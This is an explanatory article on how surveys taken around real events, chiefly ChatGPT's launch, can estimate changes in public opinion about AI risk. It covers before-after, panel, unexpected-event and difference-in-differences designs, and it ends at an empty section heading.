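# Real events as natural experiments on public opinion about AI risk

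## How a real event can be used to measure a change in opinion

Public opinion about AI risk is what people believe about the harm that artificial intelligence may do, from lost jobs and faked videos to human extinction, and what they want governments to do about it. Surveys have covered AI for more than a decade. Since late 2022, a few events have changed within days how much people hear about it: OpenAI's launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the warnings that researchers and executives signed in the spring of 2023, the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and the laboratory incidents and new warnings of 2026. Do such events change public opinion about AI risk, and by how much?

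A shock is an event that no researcher arranged and that suddenly changes what many people hear about AI. A natural experiment is a study that uses a shock, instead of random assignment by a researcher, to divide people into exposed and unexposed groups.

The more familiar tool is the survey experiment, in which a researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different information and compares their answers. In a recent example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material like what they might find while browsing, and then answered again. Because participants received packets at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the packets.

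A survey experiment is a sound way to estimate the effect of a text on people who have just read it, but it doesn't estimate how many people would come across the text in ordinary life. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) points out that a survey experiment all but forces people to see a message, while outside the survey the message competes with other news and many people miss it. *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) found larger effects from newspaper material in the laboratory than in the field. An experiment could therefore correctly find that an essay on extinction risk from AI had a ten-point effect on its readers, even in a year when national opinion did not change.

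The effect of an event on opinion is the difference between what people think after it and what the same people would have thought on the same day had it not happened. Nobody can observe the second, and the four designs below differ in how they estimate it. Researchers also have to define what would have happened instead of the event. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, note that comparing an event with its last-minute postponement is different from comparing it with a world in which nobody ever planned it. For ChatGPT, the alternative might be a world in which OpenAI delayed the launch by a month, or a world without chatbots. Surveys taken a few weeks either side of the launch can at best be used to estimate the effect of launching then rather than a month later.

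### Repeated cross-sections

The simplest stand-in is what a similar group of people said shortly before. In a repeated cross-section, a pollster puts the same questions to a fresh sample of people each time. Suppose that 1,000 adults answer in October and 50% say they worry about AI. A company releases a startling new system in November. In December another 1,000 adults answer, and 53% worry. The before-after difference is

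D = p₂ − p₁ = 53% − 50% = 3 points,

where p₁ is the share before the event and p₂ the share after it. Two samples drawn from an unchanged public would also differ a little by luck. The standard error measures how much:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two samples. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is 2.2 points. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 7.4. The poll is compatible with no change at all, and equally compatible with a shift more than twice as large as the one it found.

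How large must the samples be? By convention a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each sample is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / D²,

with D written as a fraction, so 0.03 for 3 points. Starting from 50%, the formula gives these figures:

| Real rise from 50% | People needed in each sample |
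|---|---|
| 1 point | about 39,200 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 3 points | about 4,350 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 10 points | about 385 |

Because D is squared, detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many people. These figures also assume simple random samples. Pollsters who weight their data to match the population usually need more people for the same precision.

Few surveys of opinion about AI come near the 4,350 respondents per wave needed to reliably detect a 3-point shift on a question that splits people evenly. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,514 Swiss respondents before ChatGPT's launch and 1,488 after it, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 5 points on such a question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) drew on 524 elected officials in the spring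 of 2022 and 504 in May and June of 2023, enough to detect a shift of about 9 points. Smaller shifts may well have happened in either population, even if a study found "no significant change". With 1,000 people per wave, a real 3-point rise would be statistically significant only about one time in four.

### Panels

A panel is a survey that questions the same people more than once. Take the same invented figures, 50% in October and 53% in December, but let the same 1,000 people answer both times. Now the pollster can see who moved. Say that 80 people who did not worry in October worry in December, and that 50 made the opposite journey. The net change is again 3 points, but the standard error depends only on the people who moved:

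SE = √[ (a + b) − (a − b)²/n ] / n,

where a and b are the numbers who moved in each direction. Here it comes to 1.1 points, half the figure for two fresh samples, and 3 points stands clear of chance. The gain depends on people answering consistently. If 200 had moved one way and 170 the other, as can happen when a question is unfamiliar and respondents half guess, the standard error would be 1.9 points and most of the advantage would be gone.

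A panel also rules out the possibility that December's respondents were a different sort of person from October's, at least among those who stay in it. But answering the first questionnaire affects the answers to the second, a problem survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone asked about AI in October may start to notice stories about it. Others remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Bertoli and colleagues simulated a panel in which one respondent in five repeats the earlier answer, and found that an average effect of 5 points on a 100-point scale appears as about 4.

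The proposed remedy is to give each person two different questionnaires in random order, one before the event and one after, so that nobody answers the same question twice. In the simulation, the ordinary panel still did better with 1,000 respondents because its greater precision outweighed the bias from repeating questions. The two-questionnaire design did better once there were about 3,500 respondents. It only works for events whose date researchers know in advance, which excludes most shocks.

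Spacing the survey waves further apart reduces conditioning but leaves more time for other events to affect opinion. No interval avoids both problems, though some balance them better than others.

### The unexpected-event design

Sometimes an event happens in the middle of a survey. For example, a pollster might question 200 people a day for twenty days, and an AI company might admit to a serious accident on the tenth evening. By then 2,000 people have answered, and another 2,000 answer afterwards, recruited in the same way and given the same questionnaire. If 50% of the early group and 53% of the late group worry about AI, the difference is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points, the same as for two separate samples of that size. The two groups are only days apart, whereas two separate polls might be months apart, so much less else can have changed between them.

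Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, give two conditions for this comparison. The time when a person answers must be unrelated to that person's opinions (ignorability), and it must affect the answers only through the event (excludability). The first condition fails more often than one might expect. In most of the 21 countries in one round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach also answered later. Older people and those out of work answered early. People interviewed after an event halfway through fieldwork therefore tend to be harder to reach than those interviewed before it, whether or not the event changed anyone's opinion.

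In their worked example, the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris on 7 January 2015 fell within the French fieldwork of that survey, which ran from October to March. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 higher among people who answered after the attack. But these later respondents were also younger, better educated and less likely to have voted for the governing party. So Muñoz and colleagues kept only people who answered in the twenty days before or after the attack, reweighted the earlier respondents to resemble the later ones, and compared people within the same region. In this case the estimate rose to 1.07, but the sample shrank from 1,867 people to 301.

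Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 checked whether the two groups had similar backgrounds, but only 11 checked whether opinion was already moving before the event, and only 8 examined who had failed to answer. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, emphasizes that if interviewers work through a country region by region, people interviewed before and after the event may differ as much in where they live as in when they were interviewed. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, proposes combining the design with panel data, which would let researchers check what people interviewed after the event had thought earlier.

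AI events are harder to use as natural experiments than earthquakes are, because people often choose their dates. A company picks the day it releases a product, and the organisers of an open letter pick the day they publish it. Even if the event surprises the public, its date may have been chosen because attention to AI was already rising. A rise in worry measured after the event may therefore have begun before it.

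### Difference-in-differences

The designs so far compare a time before with a time after. A fourth adds a comparison between people. Some follow the news closely and others hardly at all, so a shock should move the close followers more, while whatever else is drifting in the background ought to move both groups alike. The difference of differences is

DD = (after − before, more exposed group) − (after − before, less exposed group).

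Suppose half of the people in each sample of 1,000, October and December, read the news daily. Worry about AI rises from 54% to 59% among daily readers and from 46% to 47% among the rest. The overall figures are still 50% and 53%, and the difference in differences is 5 − 1 = 4 points.

The method assumes that average opinion in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, even if it started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. The method also assumes that the event had no effect before it happened. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) show in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that under these two conditions the formula recovers the average effect on the treated group, provided the comparison group was not exposed to the event. That is hard to ensure with AI news, which reaches nearly everyone. If the comparison group has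 also heard the news, subtracting its change removes part of the effect. The basic form of the method, with two groups and two periods, is well understood, but Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) write in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that practice becomes ad hoc once researchers go beyond it.

The estimate is also less precise, because each of the four groups of 500 people adds sampling error. The hypothetical 4-point estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the plain before-after difference from the same 2,000 interviews.

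Barabas and Jerit applied the method to a warning that the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, issued about its finances in April 2007. A survey asked the same 163 people before and after the warning whether Medicare or Social Security would run short of money first. The share who knew that it was Medicare barely changed overall, from 47% to 45%. It rose by 8 points among the 53 people whose main news source had carried the story and fell by 5 among the other 110. The estimated effect of the coverage is the difference between these changes, 13 points, with a standard error of 9. More than a third of that estimate comes from the fall in the group whose news source had not carried the story. Counting the fall is correct if the exposed group would have changed in the same way without the coverage, but if the fall is noise, the estimate is too high.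 We can't tell from the data which is the case.

The researchers sorted people by asking for each person's main source of news and checking what it had carried about the event. This is better than asking people afterwards whether they heard about the event and comparing those who say yes with those who say no. People who already worry about AI are more likely to notice and remember a story about it, so that comparison can show a difference in opinion even if the event changed nobody's mind.

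### The population effect and the effect per exposed person

Suppose now that the 3-point rise is real and that only 40% of the public heard the November news. Two quantities describe what happened. The population effect is the average change across everyone surveyed, whether or not they heard of the event; statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. Here it is 3 points. The effect per exposed person divides it by the change in the share of people exposed:

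effect per exposed person = population effect / change in share exposed = 3 / 0.40 = 7.5 points.

If 60% of people heard nothing about the event and did not change their opinion, a 3-point rise across the whole public must come entirely from the other 40%, who must have moved by 7.5 points on average.

The divisor is the change in the share of people exposed, which is smaller than the share exposed after the event if some people were exposed already. For example, if exposure means having heard a warning that AI could cause human extinction, perhaps 20% had heard one before the event and 60% after it, a change of 40 percentage points. If opinion moved by 3 points, the estimated effect of exposure is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points. Dividing by 60% would give 5 points and understate the effect.

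Division enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. With samples of 1,000, the interval around the effect of 7.5 points per exposed person runs from about −3 to +18. With 4,350 people per sample, the size calculated earlier, it still runs from about 2 to 13, even if the pollster knows the 40% exactly.

A similar division works for a difference in differences. Say that 60% of the daily news readers heard about the event and 20% of the rest did. Opinion moved 4 points more among the readers, and their exposure was 40 points higher, which gives 4 / 0.40 = 10 points per exposed person. The simple before-after comparison gave 7.5. The two results would differ in this way if opinion would have fallen by 1 point in both groups without the event, because the simple comparison doesn't account for that fall. An effect of 10 points per exposed person would then add 6 points among the readers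 and 2 among the rest, and subtracting 1 from each leaves the 5 and 1 that the polls recorded. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) states the conditions for using this second calculation with repeated cross-sections. One is that exposure, as well as opinion, must have been on parallel trends in the two groups.

Both calculations assume that the event did not affect people who did not hear of it. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) calls this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, meaning that whatever divides people into groups can affect the outcome only through the treatment. It is easily violated. For example, a man who never read about the accident may grow more worried because his daughter, who did, now talks gloomily about AI. If opinion among the 60% who missed the news moved by just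 1 point through such channels, that accounts for 0.6 points of the 3-point rise, and the estimated effect among those who heard falls from 7.5 points to 6.

Bertoli and colleagues count everyone who lived through an event as treated, including those who never learned of it, because any line between exposed and unexposed people is arbitrary. For example, it is unclear whether one minute of television should count as exposure. Muñoz and colleagues take a middle position and advise reading the before-after difference as a population effect whenever some people may have missed the news. Only one of the 44 studies in their review did so.

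The population effect is the right measure of whether public opinion changed, and it is also more reliable than the effect per exposed person. Researchers need the effect per exposed person when they compare an event with a survey experiment, where nearly everyone reads the message.

### What has to hold, and what breaks it

Bertoli and colleagues write the error in a before-after comparison as a sum, which makes the ways of going wrong easier to keep apart:

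observed difference = effect of the event + differences in who answered + other changes over time + anticipation of the event + changes in misreporting.

A researcher who credits the whole difference to the event is assuming that the other four terms are zero, or that they cancel.

The people who answer before and after the event must be alike. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT and found that the conversation grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it late, and much less because early enthusiasts changed their minds. A chart of average sentiment would have looked as if people had changed their minds. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) raises the same doubt about a public consultation on the police budget in Austin, Texas, where the answers shifted after a shock.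 Properly drawn samples are much less exposed to this problem, but news about AI may still make people who care about AI more willing to take a survey on it, and weighting by age and education does not correct for that. Bertoli and colleagues prove that filling fixed quotas before and after an event can even enlarge the bias, for instance when the errors among the people kept and the people turned away would otherwise have offset each other.

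The comparison requires that nothing else affecting opinion happens between the two measurements. Muñoz and colleagues separate reactions that the event itself sets off, such as ministers' statements and a wave of commentary, from unrelated events that coincide with it. When there are reactions, the estimate measures the combined effect of the event and the reactions to it, whereas an unrelated event can make the estimate wrong. Such coincidences are nearly certain when the gap is long. ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development both came out between the two surveys of local officials, which ran in the spring of 2022 and the early summer of 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk while the second survey was under way. *Environmental Threat and the Nation* (2026), which compares attitudes before and after earthquakes,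 has gaps of two to eleven years between survey waves, so it treats its estimate as a shift between waves rather than an immediate response.

A researcher can partly check whether something else changed opinion by looking at a question the AI event should not have affected, such as one about vaccine safety. If those answers changed too, something broader was going on. Another partial check is to run the same comparison on the same dates a year earlier. Comparing places is harder for AI events. After a bombing in one country, researchers can compare opinion there with opinion in other countries, but the tweets about ChatGPT's launch came from 117 countries.

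The question and the source of the sample must stay the same. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) describes the redesign of an official Dutch survey, after which year-on-year differences mixed real developments with sampling error and the effects of the redesign. Changing pollsters causes a similar problem. *Ctrl-Shift* (2021) compared attitudes to privacy in 2019 and 2021 using identically phrased questions, but one set of respondents came from the Pew Research Center and the other was recruited for the study. The paper acknowledges that this difference may be confounded with change over time. Researchers studying opinion on AI will be strongly tempted to compare polls by different firms, because often one firm polled before an event and another after it, but no single firm did both.

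Finally, there must be no pre-trend, meaning a change in opinion already under way before the event. If the invented series also included an August poll with worry at 47%, worry would have risen 3 points from August to October, before the event, and 3 more from October to December. The trend alone would account for December's figure, without any effect from the event.

One earlier poll is a weak guide, however. The 3-point difference between it and October's poll has a standard error of 2.2 points, as does the difference between any other pair in the series. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for differing trends before an event often have low power, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. They describe a better procedure, which is to work out how large a difference in trends would change the conclusion. With a single series, if opinion never moved by more than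 2 points between polls before the event, one might assume that it would have moved by at most 2 points without the event. The 3-point rise then implies an effect of between 1 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

A trend in opinion before an event may partly reflect anticipation of that event. If a company hints at a product for weeks, or an announcement leaks early, some opinions may have changed before the "before" poll. Comparing the polls from before and after the event then understates the episode's total effect.

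### Which opinion moved

Polls about AI group at least four outcomes together as "concern", and an event can change one without changing the others. General concern is a feeling about AI as a whole, often measured on a scale from excited to worried. Belief in extinction risk is a judgement of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Support for regulation is a preference about what governments should do. Issue importance is how much a person cares about AI compared with other issues.

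A person's estimate of the risk from AI does not determine what they want done about it. One respondent may put the chance of extinction near zero and still want strict rules because of faked videos, while another may think catastrophe quite likely and still rank AI below the cost of housing. Better studies measure these views separately. The survey of local officials distinguished perception of risk from views on regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey conducted around a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The survey asked separately how likely a catastrophe was and how much priority the world should give to preventing one.

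*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though the words mean different things. It also notes that artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical kind of system that most warnings about extinction concern, is almost absent from the empirical work. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. This lack is often the main obstacle to measuring an event's effect on opinion, because a pollster must have asked about extinction in the same words before the event, and usually nobody did.

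Some polls with no baseline from before the event use a perceived-change question, which asks people afterwards whether the event changed their view. The answers are people's own descriptions of how their minds changed, and some who say yes may have been worried all along and see the event as confirmation. A perceived-change question cannot replace subtracting opinion measured before the event from opinion measured after it.

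The four outcomes also differ in how much they can increase. Dreksler and colleagues report general public support for regulating AI and managing it carefully. If 80% of people already favour regulation, an event can persuade only the remaining 20%, so a lack of change on that question is weak evidence that the event had no effect on people. Issue importance usually starts low, since few people name AI when a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country. Muñoz and colleagues suggest using that question as an indirect test of whether people noticed news of an event. If no more people name AI after the event, a lack of change in views on extinction risk most likely means that few people were paying attention.

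## The launch of ChatGPT: comparing different samples from before and after

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several research groups had surveyed people about AI in the two years before, and in 2023 they asked new samples the same questions. None of them could have planned around the launch, so their surveys form a rough natural experiment. In each of the main studies, at least one opinion changed by more than chance would explain. However, the surveys were between eight months and just over two years apart, and a great deal else happened in that time.

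### Swiss views of decisions made by AI

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. They also said how much control humans should keep over each decision.

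The main result in the abstract is that the proportion of respondents who find AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The unrounded figures are 23.87% and 30.09%, so the rise is 6.2 points rather than 7. Both figures are averages over the seven decisions, not shares of people, so someone who rejects AI only for releasing prisoners counts as one-seventh of a respondent.

How precise is the 6.2? If each respondent had given a single answer, the standard error would be

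√[ 0.239 × 0.761/1,514 + 0.301 × 0.699/1,488 ] = 1.6 points,

and the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 9 points. Seven answers from each person hold more information than one, which should narrow the interval. Weighting widens it. Nearly half of each sample had a university degree, so the weights had to count less educated respondents more heavily, and unequal weights cost precision. The paper marks the rise as significant at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level, which a standard error of 1.6 would normally have reached. A standard error nearer 2 fits better and gives an interval of about 2 to 10 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation on either figure.

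The share of answers in the next category, "rather not acceptable", fell slightly, from 23.4% to 22.0%. The two negative categories combined rose from 47.3% to 52.1%. Part of the headline rise may therefore come from people who already disliked the idea and now disliked it more. Because the samples were separate, researchers cannot check this by tracking how individuals' answers changed.

Demand for human control grew by about as much. The share of answers in favor of humans deciding without any AI involvement rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most of this increase came at the expense of arrangements in which an AI decides and a human can step in, which fell from 30.0% to 26.1%. The most popular arrangement in both years was for a human to decide with advice from an AI (42.1%, then 40.6%). Only 7.9% of answers in 2022 favored letting AI decide alone, so that share could not fall much.

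Baumann and colleagues also report that the gaps between social groups widened. These were the averages for medical diagnosis, where 5 means that AI is definitely acceptable:

| Group | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |

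The evidence that some groups changed more than others is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. In its regressions, people with only general education were 0.28 below graduates in 2022 and 0.49 below them in 2023, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.09. The gap therefore widened by 0.21, with a standard error of √(0.11² + 0.09²) = 0.14 and a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.49. The same calculation gives a widening of 0.14 between women and men (standard error 0.15) and 0.32 between French and German speakers (standard error 0.19). All three intervals include zero. The paper relies on a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two falls.

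Some of the changes are harder to attribute to chance. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide whether to stop a therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while among German speakers it rose from 28% to 32%. Even with only 100 French speakers in each sample, a 26-point rise would be almost four standard errors. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French-language and German-language media presented AI differently, but they did not analyse the coverage.

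The Swiss study measured a narrow kind of opinion. Respondents first read a definition of AI that covered voice assistants, recommendation systems and self-driving cars, and an instruction to leave aside "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. None of the seven decisions involves a chatbot. If ChatGPT caused the change, people must have applied their impression of it to quite different machines. The study cannot show whether anyone became more worried about human extinction.

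### Perceived threat in the United States

The American AIMS survey (short for AI, Morality, and Sentience) comes closer to measuring views on risk. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares the survey's main waves, which sampled 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. The researchers balanced both samples to match the census and excluded 2021 respondents from the later wave. Three statements, each beginning "Robots/AIs may be harmful to", measured perceived threat. The intervals below are calculated from the published shares and the sample sizes.

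| May be harmful to | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2023 | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 | 4 to 12 |
| people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 | 2 to 10 |
| future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 | 2 to 9 |

The most personal item rose the most, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the items by size of increase. "May be harmful" is also a weak claim that a person could accept because of spam calls, lost work or the end of the world, and the answers don't show which. AIMS included questions about extinction only in a supplementary survey in mid-2023, which had no counterpart in 2021.

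The write-ups differ on how much else changed. Sentience Institute's press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), leads with alarm. The fuller report on the same two waves, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), describes public opinion as largely consistent with 2021. Of the 93 items and indices compared, nine changed significantly after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, four or five would be expected to show a significant change even if opinion had not changed. Perceived threat was among the nine, so its change is one of the sturdier findings. The 2025 paper used a different test and reports a larger number of significant changes.

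Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. The p-value was 0.046, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correction raised it to 0.1005, just above the researchers' cutoff of 0.1. Missing the cutoff so narrowly makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, but the interval for the change runs from roughly zero to 8 points, which is weak support for the abstract's statement that people became more opposed to building digital minds. Anthis and colleagues report no significant change in support for the two other bans included in both waves, on robot-human hybrids and on humans enhanced with AI.

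People probably did come to expect sentient AI sooner between 2021 and 2023, but the fall in the median forecast, from ten years to five, is not a good measure of how much sooner. Pauketat and colleagues found the change non-significant, while the later paper calls it significant but advises caution because the instructions had changed. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never come and −1 if they thought it already existed. In 2023 the researchers swapped the two codes. Someone in 2021 who believed that sentient AI was already here, and typed 0 to mean no years from now, was recorded as answering "never". If people made that mistake, the swap could produce fewer "never" answers and more "already" answers in 2023 without anyone changing their mind. But a separate question, on how likely sentient AI is within 100 years, was asked the same way both times, and the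 average answer rose significantly, to 64.1%.

Another pair of American polls has a much better baseline. The Harris Poll questioned 2,050 adults for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, from 3 to 7 November 2022, about three weeks before the launch, and 48% said that AI is safe and secure (MITRE, 2023). MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that the figure was 39% in July 2023. Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023) gives the July sample as 2,063 adults. With samples of this size, the fall of 9 points has an interval of about 6 to 12 points. Support for regulation had little room to rise, because 82% in the November poll already thought that AI should be regulated.

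### Whether human-level AI is possible, and whether to build it

For *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jones and Skiena (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023. They described a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They then asked separately how far people agreed that such a system is possible to build, that somebody should build it, and that it should have the same rights as a human being.

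Agreement that human-level AI is possible rose significantly, and opposition to giving it human rights grew stronger. Support for building it did not change significantly, and the average answer was weakly in favour both times. But samples of 500 can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. If support for building human-level AI had fallen as much as perceived threat rose in the AIMS survey, Jones and Skiena would quite likely have missed it.

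The source of respondents also changed. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that the 2021 sample came from Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, and the 2023 sample came from Prolific. Google Surveys mostly reached people who were browsing websites, while Prolific pays people who sign up to take part in studies. People who sign up may well know more about software than the average American, and may have found human-level AI more plausible both before and after ChatGPT's launch.

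A general tendency to agree more on one platform could not explain the whole result, because agreement rose on one statement and fell on another. A difference in technical familiarity between the platforms' respondents might explain the rise in perceived feasibility, but it's less obvious why it would increase opposition to rights for machines. Running both platforms side by side for a month would have shown whether the switch accounted for the result, but this became impossible once Google had closed its service. Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in 2024 with the 2023 method, which would make later comparisons sounder but would not fix this one.

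### Local officials and regulation

The largest shift was among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June of 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase of 18 points with an interval of about 12 to 24.

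A change in who answered doesn't explain the shift in support for regulation. Republicans, who were less supportive of regulation, made up 55% of the 2022 sample and 59% of the 2023 sample. That difference alone would have lowered overall support by about a point.

Republican support for regulation rose from 43% in 2022 to 68%, while Democratic support rose from 75% to 84%. However, when Hatz and colleagues compared the parties' shifts on the full five-point scale, with weights and controls, they found no statistically significant difference. Part of the reason may be that Republican support had more room to rise. In 2022, 57% of Republicans did not support regulation, and a 25-point rise is equivalent to persuading 44% of them. Among Democrats, 25% did not support it, and a 9-point rise is equivalent to persuading 36% of them, which is a similar proportion.

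The paper describes views on specific policies and on the effects of AI as stable. The evidence that policy views were stable is weak, because each official saw only five of the fifteen proposals, chosen at random. Each proposal therefore had about 170 answers per wave, which is enough to reliably detect a shift of about 15 points but not one much smaller. A similar problem may affect the questions about effects between 2025 and 2050, because each official saw only some of those too.

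Answers did change on one question that was put to all respondents. In 2022, 35% of officials expected the overall impact of AI up to the year 2100 to be negative and 37% expected it to be positive. A year later, 55% expected it to be negative and 22% positive. The researchers had built a survey experiment around this question, so the answers are a less straightforward measure of opinion than those to the other questions. Even so, a 20-point rise in pessimism is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that officials' expectations of AI did not shift after ChatGPT.

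### Can ChatGPT take the credit?

The surveys show that opinion changed between 2021 or 2022 and mid-2023 in two countries, among politicians as well as the public. Whether the change can be attributed to the launch of ChatGPT depends on what else happened between the survey waves.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and a worldwide debate followed. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also reached the public that year. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable than the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that month researchers and executives signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The extinction statement came at the end of May.

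| Study | Part of the gap that fell before the launch | Other major events in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues (Switzerland) | about 55% | LaMDA, GPT-4, pause letter, extinction statement |
| AIMS main waves | about 70% | LaMDA, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Jones and Skiena | about 80% | LaMDA, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Hatz and colleagues (officials) | about 50% | LaMDA (around the end of the 2022 wave), GPT-4, pause letter, extinction statement (during the 2023 wave) |
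| MITRE and Harris Poll | about 10% | GPT-4, pause letter, extinction statement |

In most of these comparisons, about as much of the time between samples falls before the launch as after it. If Swiss acceptance of AI had been falling steadily since early 2022 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, 3.4 points of the 6.2-point drop would have come before the launch. On the same assumption, more than 5 points of the 8-point change in personal threat in the AIMS survey would also have come before it. None of the studies has two waves from before November 2022, so nobody can check for such a trend. Pauketat and colleagues warn against reading a trend into two waves.

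The MITRE polls best address this worry because nearly all the time between them falls after the launch. A steady decline could still explain the 9-point drop, but only if confidence was falling by more than a point a month. At that rate, about 74% of Americans would have called AI safe and secure two years before the first poll, which seems unlikely. Something after early November 2022 probably reduced confidence in the safety of AI.

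Comparing the gaps between surveys also rules out some events as the sole cause. The LaMDA dispute fell outside the gap between the two MITRE polls, so it can't explain the change between them. The AIMS and Jones and Skiena fieldwork was over, or nearly over, when the extinction statement appeared, so the statement can't explain their results. But all of these studies ran their second wave after March 2023, so no comparison separates the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter. Unlike the launch of ChatGPT, the letter was an explicit warning about risk.

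If the LaMDA dispute had driven the AIMS survey's results, more people would be expected to say that some existing AI is sentient. That share was 18.8% in 2023, not significantly different from 2021. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for how analytically AI thinks rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the rating for how much it experiences emotions rose from 34.3 to 36.8. Judging by the published standard errors, only the rise in the analytical rating is much larger than chance would likely produce. People who had watched a chatbot write essays and solve problems would be expected to answer roughly this way, but GPT-4 would have left the same impression as ChatGPT.

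The AIMS questionnaire also covered animal welfare and the environment, so its results can help test whether Americans had simply become more anxious or more opinionated about everything. None of the nine significant changes that Pauketat and colleagues list concerned either subject, which suggests that whatever changed was specific to AI. The test is imperfect because those questions were about moral concern, not danger.

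Microsoft and Google hurried out their own chatbots because of ChatGPT, and the pause letter was partly a reaction to that race, so separating ChatGPT from what followed is arguably artificial. Compared with a world in which nobody released a popular chatbot, much of what happened in the spring of 2023 was an effect of the launch. In this broad sense, attributing the 9-point drop in confidence to ChatGPT is fairly plausible. But the drop would then be the effect of eight months of products, publicity and warnings, and would be little help in estimating how a single release affects opinion.

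The researchers are mostly careful about causation. Baumann and colleagues write that the generative AI boom is "associated" with lower acceptance and state that their study doesn't clarify the causal mechanisms. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences, then add that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in AI regulation. However, those analysts are explaining the activity of governments rather than the opinions of local officials.

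### When people heard of ChatGPT

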